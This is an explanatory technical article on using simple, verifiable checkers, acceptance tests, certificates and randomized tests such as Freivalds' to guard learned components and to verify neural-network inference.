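# Simple Verifiable Checkers for Complex Learned Systems

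## Why a simple program is set to check a learned one

A learned component is a part of a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on examples. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights, often millions or billions of them, until it does well on the examples. Nobody writes down the rules it ends up following. Learned components recognise pedestrians, fly drones and write software, but they are generally too complex for anyone to prove correct.

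A checker, also called a guard, monitor or watchdog, is a small conventional program that tests the learned component's output before the rest of the system acts on it. If the checker rejects the output, the system uses a fallback, which is a simple action or program that engineers already trust. The learned component is the most capable part and still does the main work. But the checker and the fallback are short enough to verify, so engineers can make guarantees about the whole system that they could not make about the learned component alone.

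Before today's machine learning, engineers devised this arrangement to check people's actions and conventional software that had grown too complicated to verify. Lui Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) starts with the example of a hospital patient who presses a button after surgery to get more morphine from an infusion pump. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, but the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does.

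### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineering distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

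Suppose a classifier for road scenes was trained on almost no night-time photographs. That gap is a fault, and it stays dormant during the day. At dusk the classifier labels a cyclist as a shadow, and the wrong label stored in the car's memory is an error. If the car then drives on without braking, that is a failure. Many errors don't lead to failures, and a checker is meant to stop more of them from doing so. A system can also fail while meeting its specification, because the specification described the job badly.

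In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can keep faults out, tolerate the faults that remain, or manage failures so that they end safely, for example by stopping a defective train. They consider keeping faults out currently infeasible as the main strategy for machine learning. This approach depends on showing, by either proof or testing, that faults are absent or very rare.

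### What a proof needs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. It works on substantial software such as seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that researchers have checked against a formal specification. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the program's behaviour satisfies certain requirements.

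For many learned components, nobody can write down the requirements. No formula defines which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, which is largely why engineers train a network for the task. Without requirements, proof is not the only thing that suffers. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) points out that unit tests and modular design also depend on specifications. Requirements for whole vehicles or robots are easier to state but seldom complete. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and experts' knowledge. Writing rules about the network's internal values instead helps little, since *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls such rules opaque and uninformative about the safety of the system.

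Size is the other obstacle, although the tools have improved a lot. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, each with a proof or a counterexample. The largest network had 138 million parameters. However, the tools prove only narrow properties. In a typical problem, the tool tries to prove that the label of one photograph stays the same when every pixel can change by up to 1/255 of its range. For one benchmark, contributors shrank vision transformers, a common design for image models, to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and these networks label only about 60% of test images correctly. Many of the tools also assume that the network's arithmetic is exact. For tools that verify the program as software, *Floating-Point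 Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons.

More computing power alone would not close the gap, because a proof that one photograph keeps its label under tiny changes does not cover the next photograph. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same complaint about robustness research in general, arguing that a car needs accurate perception, which is a different property from robustness.

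### How long testing would take

If proof is out of reach, running the component for a long time and counting failures can work for modest targets, but not for the failure rates that safety-critical systems require. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why with a short probability argument.

Assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the program has run for t₀ hours without one. The probability that it survives a further t hours is then

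((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

where a and b express what the observer believed about the failure rate beforehand. With a = 1 and b = 0, which stands for an observer who starts out ignorant, the expression shrinks to t₀ / (t₀ + t). Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. So a program with 1,000 clean hours behind it has an even chance of another 1,000, and only a one-in-ten chance of another 9,000.

Civil aviation regulators require that no catastrophic failure be expected in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, which implies a failure rate of no more than about one in a billion hours. To support such a rate by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system without a failure for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than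 a century. Self-driving cars may face a similar target. Human drivers in the United States have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want machines to do 100 or even 1,000 times better.

The calculation above assumes an observer with no other information. Aircraft can still be certified because engineers have examined the design and found reasons to think it free of faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if that examination leaves engineers 95% confident that the system contains no faults, then n hours of failure-free testing support a prediction of about 10n more. Confidence for the first 100,000 hours of service then requires 10,000 hours of testing, and experience in service can justify each later extension. A learned component lacks this advantage because nobody can examine its weights and explain why it should be right.

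Cheap computing weakens the objection somewhat, because engineers can now simulate far more hours than they could in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their argument, but hold that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulator reproduces real conditions and whether the procedure that marks each test as passed or failed is correct.

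### Sha's sorting example

A checker avoids both difficulties because it only has to show that a particular output is acceptable, not that the learned component is right on every possible input. Sha illustrates this with the example of sorting a list.

Sha's example uses two sorting programs. ComplexFastSort is fast, but engineers have been unable to verify it. BubbleSort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are out of order, is slow but has a formal proof of correctness. Sha puts the two in separate virtual machines, so that a fault in one cannot damage the other, and places a small verified object called "permute" between ComplexFastSort and the list. Through this object, ComplexFastSort can move items but cannot change, add or delete any. When ComplexFastSort signals that it has finished, the object goes through the list once and compares each item with the next. A timer, set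 according to the speed specified for ComplexFastSort, covers the case in which it never finishes.

If the input is 3, 1, 2 and ComplexFastSort returns 1, 2, 3 in time, two comparisons confirm the order and the system outputs the list. If it returns 1, 3, 2, the second comparison fails, and if it runs forever, the timer expires. In both cases BubbleSort sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, and Sha stresses that this holds for any component that replaces ComplexFastSort, including a human being. It would also hold for a neural network trained to sort.

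The check takes little computation. For a million items, a good fast sorter makes roughly 20 million comparisons and the check adds just under one million, while BubbleSort may need 500 billion. The user therefore gets nearly the full speed of the fast program whenever it works. When it fails, the total time is the time already spent plus one run of BubbleSort, so the worst case has a known limit, which a faster verified sorter would lower.

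A critical property is one that must hold for the system to be safe or correct at all. In this example, correct sorting is critical and speed is only desirable. Course slides from the University of Illinois illustrate the distinction with a grading scheme. A correct and fast program earns an A, a correct but slow one a B, and an incorrect one an F. A student called Joe knows bubble sort but has only a 50% chance of getting the faster quick sort right. If he submits quick sort alone, he fails half the time. If he adds a reliable check that switches to bubble sort when quick sort gets the wrong result, he gets an A half the time and a B otherwise.

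Sha's earlier work, which Foo summarises in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, distinguishes computational complexity, the number of steps a program takes to run, from logical complexity, the number of steps needed to verify it. For a checker or a fallback, "simple" means low logical complexity. BubbleSort is very simple in this sense, although its computational complexity is high.

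### What the order check misses

The guarantee depends on the rule against changing items. Suppose ComplexFastSort could write any output, and it returned 1, 1, 1 for the input 3, 1, 2. The order check would accept this list because no item is larger than the next, even though 2 and 3 are missing. Being in order is only a partial property, which every correct output has but some incorrect outputs have too. Correct sorting also requires that the output contain exactly the items of the input. A checker could test this by counting how often each item occurs in both lists. Sha's design makes that test unnecessary because it only allows ComplexFastSort to move items, so none can be lost.

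Accepting 1, 1, 1 is a miss, which means the checker lets a faulty output or an unsafe action through. A false alarm is the opposite mistake, where the checker rejects something acceptable. For example, a checker that required each item to be strictly larger than the one before would reject 1, 1, 2, the right answer for the input 2, 1, 1. In sorting, a false alarm only wastes time, since BubbleSort then produces the same list. Elsewhere it can do much more harm, for instance when the fallback is an emergency stop on a motorway.

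Designers often use more than one check or more than one program. In a cascade, checks run in sequence, usually starting with those that need the least computation, and any of them can reject the output. For a sorting program, the first check might compare the lengths of the two lists, the second might check the order, and the third the counts. In an ensemble, several versions or models do the same task, and the system compares their outputs or takes a vote. For example, it might compare the outputs of sorting programs written by three teams.

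### Three conditions on the checker

Sha names three properties that engineers must verify before the simple parts can protect the complex one.

The first is protection, which means that faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple component or the software that connects the two. Without separate virtual machines, a stray write by ComplexFastSort could alter the list after the check or overwrite BubbleSort itself, and the proofs about the check and BubbleSort would no longer guarantee a correct result.

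The simple parts must also run within their deadlines. If a sorted list is due in ten seconds and BubbleSort needs six, the timer has to stop ComplexFastSort before four seconds have passed so that BubbleSort can finish on time.

Sha calls the last condition fault tolerance. The simple component must work correctly despite every fault in the fault model, the list of things that engineers assume can go wrong. The guarantee covers only these faults, so if the list includes software faults in ComplexFastSort but not a power cut, the system may still fail in a power cut.

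An older method, recovery blocks, tests a result before using it. Sha's Simplex architecture extends this idea to controllers, where a program often cannot check whether a command is correct but can check whether it is safe to try.

### Guarding the component or making it trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two strategies for making learned systems safe, only one of which starts from checkers. The dependability perspective, as they call it, puts as little trust as possible in the learned component and surrounds it with simpler systems, at least some of them conventionally engineered and verified. The trustworthiness perspective tries to make the learned component itself worth relying on, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination.

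Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards guarding, mainly because assurance requires a justified claim that failures will stay below a stated rate. A verified guard can support such a claim even when engineers assume very little about the component it checks. Better training may well make failures rarer, but it does not establish that bound. Industry had already developed similar methods for using off-the-shelf software, or software of uncertain origin, in critical systems.

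Guards add complexity, and both the check and the fallback can introduce new hazards. A harder problem is that a guard needs something to check against. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate the aircraft and steer it back, so neither the check nor the fallback depends on machine learning. But a guard on a self-driving car needs the positions of other road users, which usually come from a learned perception system, and the guard won't catch that system's mistakes.

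For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and expect real systems to need both. They envisage layers in which a simpler guard checks a guard that uses some machine learning, down to one that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Sometimes it is easier to simplify the system's task. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception to share the road with cars and pedestrians, but not to run on its own fenced track.

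## Acceptance tests and self-checks inside a program

A group at Newcastle developed recovery blocks, the older method behind Sha's Simplex, in the 1970s. In *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (1978, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Randell set out to handle errors from design mistakes left in the software, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions.

### How a recovery block runs

A recovery block consists of an acceptance test and a list of programs, called alternates, that do the same job in different ways. The preferred program is the primary, and the others are spares. Melliar-Smith (1983), in *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques*, who worked on the original design, describes the steps:

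1. The system sets a recovery point, so that it can later return memory to its present state.
2. It runs the primary.
3. It evaluates the acceptance test, a true-or-false expression that changes nothing itself.
4. If the test passes, the system ignores the spares and carries on.
5. If the test fails, or if the primary crashes or runs out of time, the system restores memory to the recovery point, runs the next alternate and applies the same test.
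6. If no alternate passes, the whole block has failed. Any larger recovery block around it then restores its own earlier state and tries its own next alternate.

Copying all of memory at the start would take too long, so the system saves a variable's old value just before the program first overwrites it. Restoring those values removes every effect of the failed alternate, so the next one can run without anyone diagnosing the error. But this only works on memory. A drug that a pump has already delivered stays in the patient, so the test has to run before the result leaves the block. Programs that exchange data are also harder to restore, because restoring one may require restoring the others. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, call this the domino effect, in which a single error can make several interacting processes lose all ability to recover.

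Melliar-Smith's example is again a sorting program. The acceptance test checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input. For the input 3, 1, 2, it rejects 1, 1, 1, which the order check alone would accept. It still accepts 2, 2, 2, which is wrong but has the correct sum. The test compares sums because checking that the two lists contain the same items would take more computation.

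### Why the test matters more than the spares

Melliar-Smith used a simple probability model to estimate what recovery blocks add. Let f be the probability that a piece of code produces an error when it runs, and g the probability that the acceptance test misses the error. If f is small and the block has at least two alternates, the probability that a wrong result gets out is about

g × f

If the primary version produces a wrong result once in 1,000 runs and the acceptance test passes one wrong result in ten, the system accepts a wrong result from the primary once in 10,000 runs. Adding a third or fourth alternate hardly changes this rate, because the system runs an alternate only when the test rejects a result.

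Blocks can also contain smaller blocks. Suppose each block contains three others, to a depth of three levels, which makes 13 pieces of code. Without any tests, the program would go wrong in about 130 runs out of 10,000. With a test on every block, Melliar-Smith's formulas give about 1.4 out of 10,000, because an error in the innermost code causes a failure only if three tests miss it.

This calculation assumes that the test's misses are independent of the program's errors. Melliar-Smith considers that unrealistic for some faults. If the specification is wrong, for example, the primary, the spares and the test may all share the mistake. He therefore adds a rate F for systematic errors that no test catches, and the rate of wrong results from a single block becomes g × f + F. If a tenth of the errors in the example are systematic, wrong results fall from 10 in 10,000 to 1.9 in 10,000, about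 a fivefold improvement instead of a tenfold one. Even a perfect test for the other errors could not bring the rate below 1 in 10,000.

Thorough testing before release lowers the proportion of remaining errors that an acceptance test can catch, because it mostly removes the random coding errors that the acceptance test would also have caught. Melliar-Smith concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make flight-control software reliable enough. But he took up NASA staff's suggestion of another use for them, which resembles Sha's pairing of a fast program with BubbleSort. Engineers would validate a simple flight-control program and its acceptance test at great expense, then keep both in place while later versions with a smoother ride or better fuel economy ran as the primary.

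A strict test can require a lot of computation. Some researchers had suggested that a test should take a tenth as much computation as the main calculation, but Melliar-Smith expected the two to be comparable. For some data structures, the test takes far more. Inserting an item into a heap (a partly ordered structure) of a million items takes about 20 steps, while checking the whole heap takes about a million. Melliar-Smith's solution is to check separately that each operation made the right changes and altered nothing else. In other cases, certificates can reduce the computation needed.

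### Running the same program again

A recovery block needs a second program, and many learned components have no good conventional substitute. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) describes the retry block, a method Knight developed with Paul Ammann. When the acceptance test fails, the system runs the same program again on an input with the same meaning but slightly different numbers. An image classifier could use this method, since a photograph shifted by a few pixels still shows the same scene.

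Let p be the probability that the program fails on the original input, and q the probability that it fails again on an altered one. With n retries and a perfect acceptance test, the block fails with probability p × qⁿ. If p is one in 1,000 and q is one in 20, one retry reduces the probability of failure to one in 20,000.

The value of q varies greatly between faults. Ammann and Knight took student programs that processed radar tracks and moved every radar point a short distance in a random direction. They compared distances for one fault, and longer moves led to fewer repeated failures. They also mapped the inputs around two faults and found solid regions in which the program always failed. One region showed up on a grid with points 0.2 apart, while the other was so small that they used a spacing of one millionth. A small move easily takes an input out of the smaller region but may well leave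 it inside the larger one.

### Checks throughout a program

Programmers can also put checks at many points inside a program. Yau and Cheung's *Design of self-checking software* (1975) describes checks on a program's function, control sequence and data, which can detect infinite loops, wrong branches and damaged data structures. Most checks on loops and branches would catch few mistakes in an ordinary image network, because it performs the same sequence of arithmetic on every image. Data checks are more useful because a network's mistakes show up in its output values.

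Laprie and colleagues (1990), in *Definition and Analysis of Hardware- and Software-Fault-Tolerant Architectures*, use the term "self-checking programming" for running several self-checking components at once. Each component is either a program with its own acceptance test or a pair of programs whose results the system compares. One component supplies the output while the others stand by. If the active component fails its check, another takes over immediately, whereas a recovery block has to restore memory and start the spare from the beginning. The drawback is that all the components use computing power all the time.

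An executable assertion is a statement about a program's variables that should be true whenever the program works correctly, and the program evaluates it while running. *Executable Assertions and Flight Software* (Mahmood, Andrews and McCluskey, 1984) gives an example from navigation. The checker predicts the next longitude from the last two, as if the aircraft kept moving at the same rate, and rejects the new longitude if it differs from the prediction by more than a threshold K. After readings of 10.00 and 10.02 degrees, the prediction is 10.04. If K is 0.01, the checker accepts 10.045 and rejects 10.30.

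Sanity checks like this one differ mainly in what they compare the output with. The examples below apply five kinds to learned models.

| Kind of check | What the checker compares | Example on a learned model | A wrong output that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The output with fixed limits | A recommended drug dose must lie between 0 and 15 units | 12 units for a patient who needs 4 |
| Rate of change | The output with recent outputs | A car's estimated position may move at most 4 metres in a tenth of a second | An estimate that drifts 5 centimetres at a time into the next lane |
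| Inverse computation | The input with what the output implies | A network chooses joint angles for a robot arm, and a formula computes where the hand would end up | Angles that put the hand in the right place and the elbow through a table |
| Conservation or consistency | Parts of the output with each other or with a total | Forecasts of electricity use for each district must add up to the forecast for the city | The right total with two districts swapped |
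| Known change of input | Two outputs, before and after the change | A skin-cancer classifier must give a photograph the same label after a quarter turn | "Harmless" both times for a melanoma |

Software testers call the rule in the last row a metamorphic relation. Checking it doesn't require a known correct answer, but the model has to run at least twice. Each check in the table covers only part of what makes an output correct.

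### A dose predictor with a range check

The network in the first row might, for example, recommend insulin doses before meals. If a patient needs 4 units, the checker rejects a recommendation of 40 but accepts one of 12, which is three times the right dose and could cause dangerously low blood sugar.

Suppose 10,000 recommendations include 100 dangerous overdoses, 30 of them above 15 units. The check has 30% coverage, meaning that 30% of the dangerous failures violate the property it tests. It misses the other 70 overdoses, so the rate of dangerous doses only falls from 1% to 0.7%. If 20 other patients do need more than 15 units, the check also raises 20 false alarms. Of its 50 alarms, 30 are right, so its precision is 60%.

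Lowering the limit to 10 units might catch 55 of the overdoses but raise 200 false alarms. Precision would fall to about 22%, and nurses might start to ignore the warnings.

Using the input makes the check stricter without lowering the limit for everyone. If a doctor has prescribed one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate, a 40-gram meal calls for 4 units, and the checker could accept anything from 2 to 6, so it would now reject 12. However, if someone enters the meal as 120 grams, the formula gives 12 units and the network may well output a similar dose. Melliar-Smith's F represents this kind of shared error. The stricter check can also reject a correct dose of 7 units for a patient whose blood sugar is already high, unless the formula also accounts for blood sugar.

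### How many errors programmers' checks caught

Mahmood and colleagues measured the coverage of assertions by putting errors into the autopilot software of a commercial aeroplane. Their first assertions caught only 25% of the errors. They had placed all of these assertions in the last module and based most of them on worst-case limits, which many errors never exceeded. The software's own limiters also hid errors by cutting extreme values back to normal ones.

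For the second attempt, Mahmood and colleagues rewrote the relevant code in another language and put simpler assertions at the output of every module. Some of these checked timing. From the code, they worked out that one steering command should take about six seconds to reach its maximum at any airspeed, so an assertion required a time between 5.5 and 6.5 seconds. The new set caught 54 of 81 errors (67%). The detection rate was highest for errors in stored data (79%) and lowest for logic errors (47%). Some missed errors were in code that never ran during the test, and others did not affect the result. Mahmood and colleagues expected to catch more than 87% once they had written assertions for the other flight modes.

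These checks came from people who had studied the software closely. In *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) tested how well a larger group of programmers could write checks. They used programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment, in which students had written 27 versions of the radar software from one specification. Each of 24 programmers first designed checks from the specification alone and then added checks to an existing program after reading its code.

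Some programmers wrote much better checks than others. Some checks could have caught an error but were in the wrong place, and many others reported errors that did not exist. Checks based only on the specification did worse than a combination that also drew on the code. Still, the self-checks exposed faults that voting among the versions had missed across a million random inputs. Leveson and colleagues attribute this to the checks' access to values inside a program, whereas voting compares only final results.

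In both experiments, the checks benefited from programmers' knowledge of what intermediate values should be. Nobody knows this for most values inside a neural network. Designers can still put checks between learned components, for example between the network that detects vehicles and the one that predicts their paths, but they have little to test inside each network.

### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues applied executable assertions to learned models in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020), after first presenting the idea at a workshop in 2018. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score for how serious a likely error is, with zero meaning no alarm. It can check several moments or several models together. For instance, it can flag a car that vanishes from one video frame and returns in the next, because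 the car was probably there all along.

Kang and colleagues wrote six assertions and checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each by hand. Precision here is the share of those alarms in which the model's output was wrong.

| What triggers the alarm | Lines of code | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| A TV presenter's identity, gender or hair colour changes within a scene | 39 | 100% |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 50 | 100% |
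| A vehicle disappears from a video and quickly returns | 60 | 96% |
| A vehicle appears in a video only very briefly | 35 | 88% |
| Three detected vehicles overlap heavily | 28 | 100% |
| A camera and a lidar (laser scanner) disagree about a vehicle | 28 | 98% |

The precision is impressive for such short programs. But with only 50 alarms each, even a perfect score is compatible with a true precision of about 94%. The television recordings also came from a set already known to contain problems, so a correct alarm was more likely than on ordinary recordings.

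Precision also doesn't measure coverage, because it leaves out errors that raised no alarm. A check for flickering won't catch a vehicle that the model misses in every frame, and a check for switches between diagnoses won't catch a heart-rhythm model that gives the same wrong diagnosis throughout. Comparing camera and lidar detections raises no alarm if both sensors miss the same pedestrian. Kang and colleagues' sample code for this comparison only checks for lidar detections without a matching camera detection, so it also raises no alarm for something that only the camera detects. When the sensors disagree, the assertion shows that at least one is wrong but not which, so the system still needs a fallback that is safe whichever sensor is wrong.

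Assertions can, however, find errors that a model makes with high confidence. In the video test, some of the wrong detections the assertions caught ranked around the 94th percentile for confidence, so a monitor that flags only uncertain outputs would have missed them.

Kang and colleagues also used the alarms to improve the models. When a car vanished for one frame, their software could fill in its position from the neighbouring frames and use the result as a training label. Training on these labels raised the video model's score on a standard measure of detection accuracy from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, without new labels from people. For heart rhythms, accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%. They also used assertions to choose which video frames people should label, and reached a target accuracy with 40% fewer labels than random selection needed. This method assumes that fewer alarms mean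 a more accurate model, which held well enough in these tests but can fail if a model learns to make consistent errors.

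## Checking an answer with less work than finding it

Melliar-Smith's test accepted 2, 2, 2 as the sorted form of 3, 1, 2 because both lists have the same sum. A sorting program can close this gap by also outputting the position each item had in the input, so 1, 2, 3 comes with the positions 2, 3, 1. The checker goes through the sorted list once, confirming that the items are in order and that each one is at its stated position in the input, and crossing that position off. At the end, every position must be crossed off. The list 2, 2, 2 now fails, because only position 3 of the input holds a 2 and the program would have to use it three times.

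The positions form a certificate, which is extra output that lets a checker confirm an answer with less work than it takes to find one. A certificate proves that the whole answer is correct, not just that it has some of the right properties, so a correct checker will catch every wrong answer.

### Certifying algorithms

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, call an algorithm certifying if it outputs, with each answer, a certificate that proves the answer correct for the given input. Their introductory example uses a graph, which is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. The task is to decide whether every node can be coloured red or blue so that each edge joins a red node to a blue one.

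If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of every edge have different colours. If the answer is no, the certificate is an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of edges. In a loop of five nodes, for example, the colours have to alternate red, blue, red, blue, red, but the fifth node has an edge back to the first, which is also red. No colouring works for this loop, or for any graph that contains it. The checker only has to confirm that the edges exist in the graph, form a closed loop and are odd in number.

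Finding the certificate takes little extra work. The algorithm colours one node red, its neighbours blue, their uncoloured neighbours red and so on, and records where each node got its colour. If both ends of an edge have the same colour, the algorithm traces back from each end until the two paths meet. Together the paths have an even number of edges, so adding the edge that joins their ends completes an odd cycle.

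A user doesn't need to know why every graph that cannot be two-coloured contains an odd cycle. If that theorem were false, the program would sometimes have no certificate to output, but the checker still wouldn't accept a wrong answer. Similarly, a user can check a greatest common divisor without knowing why a certificate always exists. For 84 and 30, a program can output 6 together with −1 and 3, which satisfy −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker confirms this equation and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left side of the equation, which equals 6, so it cannot be larger than 6.

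Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher adopted certificates after a bug in their software library, LEDA. Since 1991, LEDA had included a program that decides whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines. Its algorithm had a correct proof, but in 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. It took them some days to find the mistake in the code. They then made the program support each negative answer with a piece of the graph that visibly rules out such a drawing. Their first method for finding that piece was much slower than the original program, and it took them some time to develop one that was as fast.

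McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms, and Alkassar et al. (2011) developed a method for formally verifying the checkers. As in Sha's sorting example, a neural network could replace the program and propose the colouring or the odd cycle. But many problems still lack suitable certificates. For example, a valid three-colouring proves that a graph can be coloured with three colours, but nobody knows of a kind of short proof that works for every graph that can't be.

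### Checking programs that give no certificate

Most programs output only an answer. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, defined a program checker for this case. The checker receives an input x and the program P, which it can run on other inputs as well. It must meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.
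- If P's answer for x is wrong, the checker rejects with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

The user chooses k, and k = 20 makes either mistake less likely than one in a million. If P is right about x but wrong about some other input, the checker may accept or reject. Blum and Kannan also require the checker to take less time than any program for the problem, not counting its calls to P, so that it can't just solve the problem again.

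One of their examples is a program that decides whether two graphs, G and H, have the same shape, meaning that renaming the nodes of one can produce the other. If the program answers "same", the checker calls it again to work out the renaming node by node, then confirms the renaming directly. If the program answers "different", the checker tosses a coin to pick G or H, shuffles the names of that graph's nodes, and runs the program on G and the shuffled graph. If G and H differ, a correct program outputs "same" exactly when the coin picked G. If they have the same shape, the shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from either one, so the program's output matches the coin only half the time. A wrong "different" therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

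### Freivalds' test for a matrix product

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. To find one entry of the product AB, a computer multiplies each number in a row of A by the matching number in a column of B and adds the results. For two n × n matrices, this schoolbook method needs n multiplications for each of n² entries, or n³ in total.

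In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster way to check whether a matrix C is the product AB. The checker draws a random vector r, a column of n zeros and ones. It computes Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. The two always agree if C is correct, so the checker never rejects a correct product.

If C is wrong, then the difference D = AB − C has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The test passes only if Dr is zero in every row. In row i, that means

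dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0

Suppose the checker has drawn every entry of r except rⱼ. The rest of the sum is then fixed, and changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by dᵢⱼ, which isn't zero. At most one of the two values can make the total zero, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2. It passes k independent trials with probability at most 1/2ᵏ.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a faulty chip returns 51 instead of 50. There are four possible vectors r:

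| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

The wrong product passes for two of the four vectors, exactly the limit of 1/2.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices. For n = 4096, the schoolbook method takes about 68.7 billion multiplications. One trial takes three matrix-vector products, a total of 3n² or about 50 million multiplications, which is about 1,365 times fewer. Twenty trials take about a billion multiplications, still 68 times fewer than the schoolbook method, and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times. Drawing the entries of r from a larger set reduces the number of trials needed. With S possible values instead of two, a single trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/S.

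Engineers also use plain checksums to catch hardware faults in matrix arithmetic. One such checksum compares the totals of the rows, which is the same as always setting r to (1, 1, …, 1). It takes one trial, but it always misses errors that cancel within a row. If the bottom row above came back as (44, 49) instead of (43, 50), its total would still be 93, whereas a random r would catch the error half the time. A random hardware fault is unlikely to produce errors that cancel, but someone who knows the checksum can easily arrange them.

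### Checking that a network ran as specified

Such tests are useful to anyone who runs a network on hardware they don't control. A company that sells access to a language model can save money by quietly serving a smaller model, or one with more coarsely rounded weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the original weights. Hardware can also go wrong by accident. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) describes an experiment that ran 87,840 models on five kinds of chip. Compared with an NVIDIA reference chip, the outputs diverged for 0.2% of the models on an AMD chip and for 14.1% on an Apple chip, with no error message.

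*SafetyNets* (2017) uses an interactive proof, in which a server convinces a client by answering a series of questions. The server starts with a claim about the network's output. Each exchange turns the claim into one about an earlier layer, until it concerns only the input, which the client already has.

The core of the method is the sum-check protocol, which lets a client confirm a long sum without adding it up. Take the formula g(a, b) = 2a + 3b + ab, and suppose the server claims that its values for all four combinations of 0 and 1 add up to 11. The server also sends a shorter formula, 5a + 3, for g(a, 0) + g(a, 1). The client checks that the values of this formula at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to the claimed total, 3 + 8 = 11. It then picks a random value, say a = 7, and confirms that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) equals 5 × 7 + 3 = 38. A server that claimed 12 would have to send a false formula such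 as 6a + 3, which gives 45 instead of 38. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random value from a large range will almost always expose a false formula. With 20 variables the sum has about a million terms, but the protocol needs only 20 rounds because each round removes one variable.

This method requires no trusted hardware on the server, but it is slow and only works for networks built from additions and multiplications. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) estimates that it is at least 200 times slower than running a network inside an enclave, a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from all other software. The paper's system, also called Slalom, combines an enclave with a fast but untrusted graphics chip. The chip does the matrix multiplications, and the enclave checks each one with Freivalds' test, then computes the remaining steps itself, which make up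 only about 1.5% of the work in one image network. Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as the enclave alone.

*Maverick* (2026) points out that the test saves nothing when the network multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because the check takes as many steps as the multiplication. Language models do this when they write for one user, one word fragment at a time. Tramèr and Boneh avoid the problem by having the enclave multiply the weights by a secret random vector once, in advance, and reuse the result. This works because the weights don't change between inputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, each check then takes 8,192 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. The vector has to stay secret, since otherwise the server could choose errors that cancel out.

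The other problem is rounding. Graphics chips normally round every result, so even a correctly computed product differs slightly from the exact one. Slalom avoids this by converting weights and inputs to whole numbers, which reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) keeps the rounded numbers and accepts any difference below a tolerance set from measurements on chips known to have done the computation correctly. But this also lets through errors smaller than the tolerance.

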